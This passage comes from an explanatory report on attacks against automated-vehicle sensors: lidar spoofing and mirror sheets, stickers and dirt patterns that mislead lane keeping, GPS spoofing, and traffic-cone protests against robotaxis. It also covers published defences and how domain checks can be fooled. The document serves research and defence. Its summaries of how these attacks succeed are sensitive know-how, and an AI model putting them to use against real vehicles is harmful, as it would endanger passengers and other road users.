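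The set-up also favoured the attacker in smaller ways. The device could aim only from side to side, but the road was straight and flat and the team knew the height of the lidar. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that commercial vehicles such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Before publication, the team informed companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

### Mirrors instead of lasers

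An attacker can also disturb a lidar without sending it any light. In *Invisible but Detected* (USENIX Security, 2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a flat mirror sheet on the road. It reflected the lidar's pulses away, so almost none came back and the point cloud had a hole where the road should have been.

The software then reported a car where the hole was. A real car blocks the laser and leaves a similar hole behind it, and some detectors have learned to treat the hole itself as evidence of a car. Kobayashi and colleagues traced this to KITTI, a public dataset on which many detectors train. Its annotators marked cars even when other objects hid them from the lidar. Of the 28,242 cars in the dataset, 332 have no lidar points and about 10% have ten or fewer.

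The mirror removes lidar points but also adds a false object. In outdoor tests with a stationary lidar, the team recorded 50 scans at each of five distances.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

In simulation, PointPillars detected the false car at every distance from 11 to 21 metres. The range was narrower outdoors, but a car that suddenly detects an obstacle 15 metres ahead would still brake hard. Rain, dirt, wind and the weight of passing vehicles also spoil the sheet.

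The result depends heavily on the training data. The attack did not work on PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft, whose annotators marked only objects that contained lidar points. It became much less effective when the team relabelled KITTI by a similar rule. It also failed completely against PointRCNN, a detector that uses the points on an object but not the space around them.

The proposed defence, BBValidator, counts the points inside each detected box and discards the detection if there are too few. With suitable settings it rejected the false car in all 111 attacked scans and barely changed the detector's accuracy on ordinary data. With stricter settings it sometimes discarded real vehicles. In principle it could also help a removal attack. If an attacker deletes every point on a real car, the empty patch may be the only remaining evidence of the car, and BBValidator would discard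 a detection based on that patch.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to hide real objects from a lidar and to create false ones. A lidar calculates positions as if light always travels in a straight line. If a mirror deflects a pulse sideways onto a wall and the echo returns by the same route, the lidar places the wall straight ahead, behind the mirror, at the full length of the bent path. Because the point comes from a real object and the lidar's own pulse, neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting can expose it.

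### False positions from lidar

In the attacks on Apollo's position estimate, only the GPS signal was false, and the lidar locator should have corrected it. Later work spoofs the lidar itself. *SLAMSpoof* describes spoofing attacks on three common methods that find a vehicle's position by matching lidar scans. False points make the scan fit the map best in the wrong place. The paper claims to be the first to explore such attacks in driving vehicles.

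Surroundings with many distinct features usually protect lidar positioning from false points, because the genuine points outweigh them. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that attacks succeed even in cities and indoors when the false points change over time in a coordinated way. Their defence compares the lidar position with movement measured by inertial sensors, which laser light does not affect. They report that it detects the attacks accurately and reduces the resulting drift. Inertial estimates build up error over time, so the comparison should work better against a sudden shift than a slow one.

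### Recovering the hidden objects

A high-frequency attack leaves the true echo in place but hides it among brighter pulses. The lidar records how much light arrives over time, picks one peak, and discards the rest. Yoshida and colleagues instead kept the full record and used a neural network called PULSAR-Net to mark the false pulses, so that the lidar picks its peak from what remains. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once in slightly different directions, and the true echoes differ because each laser hits something different. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the receivers pick up the same false pulses. PULSAR-Net uses this and other differences to identify them.

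In simulated attacks on two public datasets, PULSAR-Net recovered at least 82% of the points, while simply subtracting the average of the receivers recovered at most 46%. The team then worked with a lidar supplier to build a sensor that keeps the full record, and attacked it with a real laser. With the best of three detectors, PULSAR-Net recovered 91.7% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73.2% when it moved at up to 30.5 km/h.

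These are the best published results against this attack, but more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles stayed undetected in the driving tests. The team could not repeat the same drives without an attack, so some of those vehicles might have escaped detection anyway. The method also needs access to data that most lidars discard, which rules out a simple software update for older vehicles.

In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a defense against attackers who hide a vehicle from lidar by placing specially chosen objects near it. Before the detector receives the scan, their software estimates where the hidden vehicle's surface should be and removes the points that do not belong to it. They report high detection rates with little delay, but the rates count only scans under attack, so they do not measure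 false alarms on ordinary roads.

### An empty road and the domain check

Injecting false objects makes a scene look harder than it is. The false wall made the Autoware vehicle stop, and a domain check that considers traffic or obstacles might return "outside" because of the extra objects. Such a false rejection has its own dangers, but at least the system reacts to the supposed obstacle, and people nearby can see that the vehicle has stopped with nothing in front of it.

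Removing an object from the lidar data makes the scene look easier. An empty road in good weather is about the simplest condition in any operating domain, and it must be common in the data developers use to build one. It would probably score close to 1 in the anchor-point method of Christensen and colleagues. The check returns "inside" and does not trigger a fallback. In the Autoware test, the vehicle's driving mode was "follow" when it detected the dummy ahead and "forward" when the attack hid the dummy.

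Hiding a pedestrian from the lidar causes a false acceptance if the operating domain excludes roads with pedestrians, because the vehicle wrongly judges that it is inside its domain. If the domain allows pedestrians, the vehicle fails inside its domain, as in the earlier example of the hidden stopped car.

Removing an object is harder for the attacker than adding one. As Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out, a false wall that appears in only a few scans can cause hard braking, whereas a pedestrian has to stay hidden in scan after scan. A longer confirmation time helps against brief phantoms but makes removal easier, because the attack can still work if the pedestrian occasionally shows up in a scan.

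A domain check could require evidence that a road is empty, instead of treating the absence of detected objects as sufficient. On an empty road, the lidar receives echoes from the asphalt. A Physical Removal Attack leaves a gap where those echoes should be, and high-frequency removal leaves scattered noise. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think the noise should be easy to detect, and they urge manufacturers to check that the lidar is working and to slow the vehicle when it is not. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malicious software inside the lidar, also describes jamming from outside as typically detectable because the density of points changes abruptly.

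Detecting the noise is easier than recovering the pedestrian, and it is enough to start a fallback. But lidars also lose points without an attacker, and Kobayashi and colleagues list glass, mirrors, materials that absorb infrared light, and surfaces out of range as causes. Even on plain asphalt, beams from a roof-mounted lidar can hit the ground more than a metre apart, so a small patch may contain no points. A check that required echoes from every part of the road ahead would reject many ordinary roads, but loosening it would leave gaps where an attacker could hide something.

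## Road markings that steer a car out of its lane

A mark on the road, unlike a projected lane line, keeps working without anyone there to operate it. Lane keeping is especially vulnerable to such marks because many cars find the lane with a camera alone.

### From camera image to steering

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the usual design of automated lane centring, a Level 2 feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, and a neural network picks out points that belong to lane lines. Curve fitting then turns these points into a left line and a right line. If *y*<sub>L</sub>(*d*) and *y*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) are the sideways positions of the two lines at distance *d* ahead, the car typically aims for the path halfway between them:

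y(d) = ½ (y<sub>L</sub>(d) + y<sub>R</sub>(d))

If the software places the left line a metre too far left but gets the right line correct, the path moves half a metre left. If it places both lines a metre too far left, the path moves a full metre.

A controller works out the steering angle needed to follow the path, and the car limits how quickly that angle can change. In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the limit is 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if one misread image made the controller output 90°, the steering could change by only 1.25° before the next image arrived. At 72 km/h, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. A false line therefore has to mislead the system in many images, including those taken from new angles as the car turns.

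### Keen Lab's false line

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The lab first tried to hide a lane line from the car's lane-detection software by feeding it altered camera images. Heavy noise over the left line kept the software from detecting it, but lighter noise made almost no difference. On a real road, patches around a line removed it from the car's display, but the lab thought a driver would easily notice them. It concluded that hiding a line from a moving Tesla with unobtrusive marks would be difficult.

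The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. If so, the software might also detect a line that did not exist. The lab drew three tiny squares in a camera image, and the software detected a lane line with high confidence.

For the road test, the lab put small stickers on the ground at a crossroads and switched on Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping feature. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them to the left across the crossroads. It then treated the real centre line of the road ahead as its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab gives no success rate.

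An example with invented numbers shows why good detection of worn lines can cause this problem. Suppose the software gives a fresh line a confidence of 0.95, a worn line 0.4 and a row of stickers 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 rejects the stickers but also the worn line. Any threshold low enough to accept the worn line, such as 0.3, also accepts the stickers. The tests showed that the Tesla accepted very weak evidence of a line, but the lab was guessing when it attributed this to the car's training.

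In a separate attack, the lab broke into the Autopilot computer over a wireless connection and steered the car with a gamepad. The stickers require no intrusion into the target car, although the lab used access to its own car's computer to develop them. Tesla said updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability behind the intrusion, but this statement did not cover the stickers.

### Tesla's reply and the "booby trap" objection

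Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply about the stickers alongside its findings. Tesla called the test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. Tesla made the same point about Regulus's GPS test a few months later.

According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, experts considered the attack outside the accepted scope of attacks on automated vehicles. The article names only one outside expert, Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School. He described the stickers as a deliberate modification of the road, "more akin to a booby trap", and said it would be extremely difficult to set a proper limit for such interventions.

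Dans is right that a manufacturer cannot prepare for every kind of sabotage, and a trench across the road would stop a human driver too. But a human driver would probably cross the junction without reacting to the stickers, so this trap works only on the machine. His objection does not make the car's behaviour any safer, though it is relevant to what a manufacturer should have to prevent, which also depends on how safety standards treat malicious tampering.

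### The follow-up on the same car

In 2021, Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, published a more systematic version of the sticker attack. Several of them worked at Keen Lab, and they used the same model of car with the same software version, so this was a closer study of one product and not a test of a second. They used a search program to find marks with a high score:

S = V<sub>lane</sub> / V<sub>mark</sub>

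*V*<sub>lane</sub> is the software's total confidence across the false line, and *V*<sub>mark</sub> is the total brightness the mark adds to the camera image. A high score means a barely visible mark produces a strong false line. In one image, brightening a narrow strip by about 5% of the full range created a clear lane line where the software had detected none. The search succeeded in all five settings the team tried. Scores were highest on clean ground with nothing else in view and lowest on dirty ground.

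In the road test, the team let the car cross a junction in Autosteer at about 40 km/h. The car moved 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane and kept driving there. Jing and colleagues give no success rate for this test either.

They calculate that the move took 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react to an unexpected event. The calculated time is almost certainly too short. To move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, a car that starts out going straight must accelerate sideways at about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide. The calculated time is exactly right for a car already travelling at 30° to the road, so the calculation may have left out the time needed to turn. At a more plausible 3 metres per second squared, the move takes about 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacts after 1.3 seconds would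 then find the car about 2.5 metres off course, which is still dangerous but leaves some chance of avoiding a collision.

Tesla confirmed to the team that the attack could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention. It did not mention any plan to fix the problem.

### Dirt on a marked road

Sato and colleagues take the operating domain of lane centring to be roads with lane lines, and they point out that Keen Lab's test took place where there were none. They wanted to know whether an attack could also work inside that domain. Their "dirty road patch" looks like an asphalt repair with grey stains. The real lane lines stay visible and the stains are dimmer than the lines, so a human driver sees the same lane as before, but the network detects lines that bend to one side.

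The target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to an ordinary car. The study assumed that the attacker has a copy of the system and knows exactly how it works. An attack counted as successful if the car drifted far enough to touch a lane line within 2.5 seconds, an average driver reaction time based on a California driving handbook. That required a drift of 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

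| Test | What the team falsified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Patch added to the camera images | 97.5% to 100% success, in about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Printed road at 1:12 scale, viewed by a real OpenPilot camera | Printed patch on the model road | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Patch on the simulated road | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
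| Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h | False lane lines put directly into the software | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

The average time of 0.9 seconds is shorter than both the 2.5 seconds used in this study and the reaction times that Jing and colleagues cite, so even an attentive driver would usually be too late to keep the car in its lane. But the driver might still avoid a collision after the car touches the lane line if the next lane is empty.

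In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over before reaching the patch if they saw either of its two less noticeable versions, about the same share as for a clean repair patch.

The team never tested a full-sized patch on a real road because it had no access to a private test track. The scale model shows that a printed pattern can mislead the real camera, and the Camry test shows that false lane lines can cause a collision despite the car's other safety features. No single experiment tested the full sequence from printed pattern to collision.

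Those other features did little to help in the Camry runs. The lane departure warning did not go off because it used the same false lane lines. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated.

Sato and colleagues also drew false white lines on marked roads, a stronger version of Keen Lab's method. In an area 12 metres long, these lines succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the dirt pattern. At 36 metres, the rates were 54% and 100%. Keen Lab's stickers covered less than 5 metres, so they probably worked because the junction had no real lines.

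The results apply only to OpenPilot. A patch designed for one version of its lane-detection network worked on other versions 63% of the time on average. The team tried five simple image filters as defences, but none stopped the attack without also spoiling lane keeping in normal driving.

### Misleading markings without an attacker

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, without alerting the driver. It struck a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US accident investigator, found that Autopilot had steered the car into the gore, the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp. The NTSB attributed this to limits in the vision software's ability to keep the car in the correct lane.

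Faded paint on the lane line may have misled the software, but NTSB staff could not say for sure, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. The crash had damaged the car's computer too badly for them to recover video that might have settled the question. The NTSB did conclude that the lack of stripes inside the gore probably did not contribute to the crash.

However, the error was repeatable. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) reports that the driver had complained about Autopilot steering towards the gore on earlier trips, and that the car's data showed him correcting it. A permanent feature of the road may have caused the error each time, much as a sticker would.

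The crash also weakens Tesla's argument that the driver can always override Autopilot. CollisionWeek (2020) reports that Autosteer began steering left about 5.9 seconds before impact, more than twice the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allowed for a driver to react. The driver did nothing, most likely because he was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB partly blamed the car's ineffective monitoring of his attention.

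Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond one stretch of road. In *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports that test drives of a Model S on public roads suggest lane markings may confuse Autopilot. *LanEvil* (2024) tests lane-detection software against "environmental illusions", misleading conditions in the surroundings that can occur without an attacker. Its proposed training method improved robustness to lighting effects by a modest 3.76%.

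### Newer driving systems

Lane-detection software is easier to test alone than in a moving car, but the results can differ. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four main types of lane detection and found that standard accuracy scores did not reflect how well each type withstood attacks during driving. Tests of a single component can also exaggerate the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a component miss its target more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect a complete driving system.

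Some newer systems are end-to-end, meaning one network handles most or all of the processing from camera image to driving decision. *AD²* (2026) studies attacks on the perception of such systems in a closed loop, where each driving decision changes what the camera sees next. It also proposes a separate detector for corrupted camera images. An end-to-end system may never produce an explicit pair of lane lines, which would make it harder to check whether the lines it relies on are plausible.

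There seems to be no published test of false road markings on a current production car, so it is unknown whether a Tesla sold today would follow Keen Lab's stickers.

### What a rule about visible lines certifies

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB wanted Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions for which it was designed. Visible lane lines would be one such condition for a lane-keeping feature. Autopilot already had something like a check for them. The driver in another crash the NTSB investigated, in Culver City, California, said a light sometimes came on to signal him to take control when the car could not detect lane markings.

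Such a check shows only that the software has detected lane lines, which may not be real. The stickers could therefore cause a false acceptance, as in the motorway example, although neither sticker study reports testing the warning.

The dirty road patch instead causes a failure inside the operating domain, as hiding a stopped car from the lidar does. The real lane lines are still there, but the software detects their shape incorrectly. A rule that requires only visible lines does not cover this error.

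Jing and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that requires detected lines to have a normal width. This would exclude their narrow stickers, but it might also exclude some worn real lines, and an attacker could respond by painting full-width lines. It would not stop the dirty patch attack, because the real lines there already have a normal width.

Comparing the detected lines with a detailed map could expose both attacks. LD3 makes the same comparison to detect a false position, but a mismatch does not show whether the position or the lines are wrong. Sato and colleagues also warn that ordinary errors in position and lane detection would cause false alarms. On their narrow local road, a car touches the line after drifting only 28.5 centimetres, so the comparison would have to be accurate to well under that distance to detect the attack in time.

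## What the attacks have in common and where they differ

The table sorts the main attacks so far by what they mean for a conditional guarantee. "Failure inside the domain" means a domain check would correctly return "inside" but the vehicle would still fail. "By inference" means the error follows from how such a check would work, though nobody tested one.

| Attack | What the attacker falsified | Explicit domain check deceived? | Kind of error | Target | Where shown | Seen outside tests? |
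|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False airport | Satellite position | Yes, a geofence | False rejection | Consumer drone | Real drone | False airport positions, yes; a drone reacting to one, no |
| Steering a drone | Satellite position and speed | No | False acceptance at a geofence, by inference | Commercial drones | Outdoor flights, one simulation | Spoofing apparently aimed at drones, yes |
| False position in a swarm | One drone's reported position | No | Failure inside each drone's limits | Research algorithms | Simulation | None found |
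| Patterned umbrella | Apparent size of a person | No | Failure inside the domain | Consumer drones, research models | Real flights | None found |
| False motorway exit | Satellite position | No | Failure inside the domain | Level 2 car | Public road | None found |
| FusionRipper and The Ghost Navigator | Satellite position | No | False acceptance, by inference | Open-source driving software | Recordings, simulators, slow research vehicle | None found |
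| Phantom signs, people and lane lines | Camera scene | No | Failure inside the domain | Level 0 device, Level 2 car | Public and closed roads | None found |
| False lidar object | Lidar points | No | False rejection, by inference | Commercial lidars, open-source software | Slow research vehicle | None found |
| Object hidden from lidar | Lidar points | No | Failure inside the domain, or false acceptance if the domain excludes the object | Commercial lidars, open-source software | Car with a human driver at 60 km/h, slow research vehicle | None found |
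| Mirror on the road | Lidar echoes | No | False rejection, by inference | Research detectors | Simulation, stationary lidar outdoors | None found |
| Stickers at a junction | Lane line | Not tested | False acceptance, by inference | Level 2 car | Road | None found |
| Dirty road patch | Shape of the lane | No | Failure inside the domain | Open-source driver assistance | Simulation, scale model, car given false lines in software | None found |

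### Written conditions and unstated assumptions

Only the false-airport attack made an explicit domain check return the wrong result. A geofence is a written condition that depends on one known input, so its designers at least know which input to protect. They can add a second source of position and test whether the geofence still fails.

Most camera and lidar attacks break unwritten assumptions rather than written conditions. Examples are the assumptions that anything shaped like a person is solid and that a direction with no recognisable object in it is clear. Engineers have no existing check to tighten, so they first have to notice the assumption and then find a measurement that would show it to be false. GhostBusters, the phantom detector, came about in this way after phantoms had already fooled a car.

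Attacks on a car's position estimate involve both written conditions and unwritten assumptions. Position is a written condition for any car restricted to approved roads, but FusionRipper succeeds because of an unwritten assumption that accurate lidar readings will outweigh a false GPS reading.

Many of the attacks also exploit a tolerance that designers had good reason to build in, such as for GPS drift, worn paint or slightly wrong pulse intervals. Making the system less tolerant can counter these attacks, but it also makes the system easier to stop.

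### Robotaxis and traffic cones

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis in San Francisco. It did this dozens of times. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reports that the group was campaigning against the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services and posted a video showing how to place the cones. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a car with a cone on it flashed its side lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone.

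According to Mission Local, the cars treated a cone as a sign of an emergency. They may instead have stopped simply because an object was right in front of their sensors. Neither Cruise nor Waymo answered KQED's questions about the cause. In *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023), Waymo said the group misunderstood how the cars work and called the protest vandalism.

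The streets had not changed and the cars with cones on their bonnets were still in their operating domain, so this looks like false rejection. Stopping was arguably correct, since a car should not drive with a loose object on its bonnet, but a human driver would get out, remove the cone and drive on. A driverless car has to wait for help, so a trivial obstruction keeps it stopped for a long time.

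The planning software can cause the same problem without anyone touching the car. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who can only place ordinary-looking objects, such as discarded cardboard boxes, near the road. The sensors detect the boxes correctly, but the planner is so cautious that it stops or abandons a manoeuvre unnecessarily. The team built a program that searches for such cases, guided by a measure of how close each trial comes to triggering one. The program found nine previously unknown weaknesses in three planners from open-source driving systems. The team explored their consequences in simulation and with recordings from real vehicles, but did not test Waymo's or Cruise's software.

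An example with invented numbers shows how a planner's caution can help an attacker. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres free on each side. If its planner requires 0.5 metres of clearance from any object, a box must lie at least 0.35 metres inside the lane to stop the car. If the planner requires 1.5 metres, a box up to 0.65 metres outside the lane is enough. The wider margin better protects a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, but it also lets someone block the road with rubbish on the verge.

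The same holds for domain checks in general. Let *R* be the set of readings for which a check returns "outside", and let *A* be the set of readings that an attacker can produce while the vehicle is really inside its domain. The attacker can force a stop whenever *A* and *R* share a reading. A more cautious check that uses the same sensors replaces *R* with a larger set *R*′ that contains *R*. Every reading that forced a stop before still does, and some new ones may as well. Extra caution can therefore make it harder for an attacker to cause a false acceptance, but it never makes it harder to cause a false rejection, so reducing both requires better evidence.

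### When stopping is dangerous

Forced stops matter partly because a stopped car is not always safe. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars interfered with rescue work, according to KQED. These incidents were separate from the cone protest, and not all were stops. Some cars drove through emergency tape or over fire hoses, while others blocked firehouse driveways or did not move for emergency crews.

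Passengers can be at risk too. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a January 2026 attack on a Waymo with three people inside. A man punched the windows and screamed at them for about six minutes. The car would not move with a person so close to it, and Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside. The car drove off once the man had stepped far enough away.

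The car's sensors worked correctly here. The car detected a person and avoided hitting him, but standing still kept the passengers within his reach. A rule that let the car push past people would be worse in most other situations. Another passenger, whose Waymo was surrounded by five people on e-bikes in Los Angeles, told the New York Times that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked. Still, the third premise of the safety argument, that the fallback reaches a safe state, depends on who is standing next to the car.

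Traffic cones can still trap automated vehicles, at least in combination with a parked car. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that the man had been stopping in front of Waymo vehicles, placing cones around them and throwing eggs since the service began in Denver in September 2026. One of the vehicles had a passenger. The district attorney's office initially saw no crime because the eggs had caused no damage, but it was still collecting evidence.

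### How far the published attacks reach

A false sensor reading becomes dangerous only if the error persists through the rest of the driving software. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in attacks from 121 papers, most of them from the previous decade. They drew a graph for each attack, leading from the sensor through errors in detection, tracking, prediction and planning to a physical result such as a collision. Each step depends on a condition. For example, a false car in the lidar data causes hard braking only if the software gives the lidar more weight than the camera and the false car appears close ahead.

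Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, about 7%, against sensor fusion. The survey does not give the number of attacks tested for their effect on a vehicle's behaviour, and it cannot be inferred from the fusion figure, because a test with fusion may end at the software's output and a test without it may involve a real car.

In eight of the twelve rows in the table above, a physical signal or object changed the motion of a real vehicle. These are well-known successes, not a representative sample. Three of the eight involved commercial cars, all Level 2 Teslas, and none involved a commercial driverless service.

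Zhang, Luo and colleagues identify several kinds of claim that weaken when the whole system is taken into account:

- **Attacks on one sensor.** A camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data.
- **Objects at close range.** A planner brakes hard only for something close, but nearby objects produce dense points that are difficult to imitate. The survey considers false objects within five metres difficult to create against modern lidars and robust detectors.
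- **Brief errors.** Tracking software ignores short gaps and isolated detections. In earlier work on predicting the paths of other vehicles, keeping up an error over six images was much harder than causing it in one.
- **Simplified software.** One attack made a parked car seem about to move, so that the victim braked. Apollo would not predict a path for a stationary car at all.
- **Staged situations.** A misread sign or a late detection leads to a crash only if the road and the traffic happen to be right for it.

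An attacker can get around some of these limits. A false object at medium range that seems to be moving into the car's path can cause the software to predict a collision, so the car may brake hard even if no false object is close to it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think existing lidar equipment could do this, but the false signal must stay steady over many scans. They also suggest using false lidar objects instead of cardboard boxes to exploit the planning weaknesses found by Wan and colleagues.

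The survey's conditions can also be too strict. In its graph, phantom images cause braking only in cars that rely on cameras alone, yet the Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian also had radar. Commercial cars evidently do not always combine their sensors the way researchers expect. The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving systems, so its findings apply to software divided into separate modules.

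In a separate survey of sensor hardware, Xiao and colleagues conclude that sensor fusion, feedback control and intelligent perception each help, but that none is a complete defence. The two surveys are compatible. Many published attacks would probably fail against a complete vehicle, but a developer can't assume that any particular attack will fail.

### Attacks outside tests

Satellite spoofing is now routine in several parts of the world. Lo, Liu and colleagues traced it in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* by looking for jumps in airliners' broadcast positions that were too large for an aircraft to have flown. They found persistent spoofing in Russia, in Myanmar and on the border between India and Pakistan, with daily incidents in many of the affected regions. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur cites a United Nations research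 institute's estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024.

The airliners were probably bystanders, like the ships that reported being at Russian airports. Lo and colleagues infer the real targets from the false tracks, many of which are circles. In Myanmar the circles were only 60 to 400 metres across, which suggests the targets were small consumer drones like those that opponents of the military government fly. The tracks near Smolensk in Russia are far larger. Lo and colleagues give their speed as about 200 kilometres per hour in one place, close to the Shahed-136 attack drone's cruising speed of 185, but as 200 knots (about 370 kilometres per hour) in another, which would fit that drone much less well. The data come from airliners, so they don't show how any drone responded.

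Cars in public service have also encountered false signals. During the Iran war in early 2026, navigation systems across the Gulf showed wrong locations. Autogo began commercial robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi on 13 March, during this interference. In The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026), a director at Autogo's parent company says the cars compare GPS with cameras and lidar and automatically discard false signals. The article gives no data to support this, and a safety officer was on board during the reporter's ride. The interference covered a whole region, and nothing suggests anyone aimed it at taxis.

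Criminals can also use false positions. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* (2026) describes the theft of server parts worth around $10 million from a lorry whose reported coordinates had apparently been spoofed. The false coordinates deceived the people tracking the cargo but did not affect how the lorry drove.

There seems to be no confirmed case of anyone using a laser, a projector, false road markings or a targeted GPS signal against an automated road vehicle in public service. This is limited evidence of safety, because a projection or a laser pulse leaves nothing behind and companies rarely publish their sensor records. The closest case is the protesters' use of traffic cones. If the cars took the cones for signs of an emergency, the protesters misled them about the scene, which is spoofing in the broad sense. People who want to stop a robotaxi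 have had little reason to try anything more elaborate.

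## How many honest sensors a domain check needs

Control theorists have worked out, at least for simplified systems, how many of a vehicle's sensors an attacker must falsify at once to cause a false acceptance. Here, an honest sensor is one whose reading stays within its stated accuracy, and a falsified sensor can report anything the attacker chooses.

### When two situations give the same readings

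If an attacker gives a vehicle outside its domain the same readings *y* as a vehicle inside it, no domain check can be right about both vehicles. Here *y* includes stored readings from the last few minutes. A map or a trained network adds general knowledge of the world, but neither can show where the vehicle is now without readings.

To put this more exactly, let Y(*x*) be the set of all readings that could reach the check when the true state is *x*, allowing for ordinary sensor error and for everything the attacker is able to do. A check that never errs is possible only if:

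Y(x) ∩ Y(x′) = ∅ for every x inside D and every x′ outside D

If two of these sets share even one reading, any answer to that reading is wrong for one of the two states.

More computing power does not help, because the spoofed readings are identical to readings from inside the domain. If a classifier accepts 99% of the readings from ordinary driving inside the domain, an attacker only has to copy one of those it accepts. Randomising the answer doesn't help either. If a check accepts the shared reading with probability *p*, it makes a false acceptance with probability *p* when the vehicle is outside the domain and a false rejection with probability 1 − *p* when it is inside. These two error probabilities always add up to 1, the same total as for a check that ignores its sensors and guesses at random.

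Restricting the attacker helps because it makes each Y(*x*) smaller. One way to do this is to add a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. Another is to use a longer memory, so that the attacker has to forge a whole minute of readings that are consistent with each other.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove a version of this limit for software that estimates a system's complete state. Some method can correct for *q* falsified sensors exactly when no two different states, each with at most *q* sensors falsified, could have produced the same data. They let false readings take any value and assume neither prior knowledge of the likely states nor a limit on the attacker's energy, though they note that either would narrow the possibilities.

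A domain check is easier, because it only has to determine which side of the boundary the vehicle is on. Suppose a drone may fly anywhere below 120 metres. Misleading the drone about its horizontal position cannot by itself cause a false acceptance. The drone needs enough honest measurements of height, and its other sensors matter only if they help establish the height.

### Three sensors and one boundary

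Suppose an operating domain consists of all positions at or above 0 metres along a road. The vehicle has three position sensors, each accurate to within 2 metres, and at most one is falsified. An honest reading of 6 metres means the vehicle is between 4 and 8 metres.

Keith Marzullo described a way to combine intervals from several sensors in *Tolerating failures of continuous-valued sensors* (1990), which *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) cites. *Time/Computationally Optimal Network Architecture* (2013) calls his method the M function. According to *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011), if at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the M function returns the smallest interval that contains every intersection of *n* − *f* of the intervals. The true value must lie in one of these intersections, and therefore in the result, because at least *n* − *f* sensors are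 honest and all of their intervals contain it.

When one of three sensors may be falsified, the method finds where two intervals overlap. The check certifies "inside" only if the whole result lies at or above 0.

| True position | Readings | Intervals | Result | Answer of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 6, 5, −3 | 4 to 8, 3 to 7, −5 to −1 | 4 to 7 | Inside (correct) |
| 1 m | 1, 1, 40 | −1 to 3, −1 to 3, 38 to 42 | −1 to 3 | Not certified (false rejection) |
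| −5 m | −5, 6, 6 | −7 to −3, 4 to 8, 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | Inside (false acceptance) |

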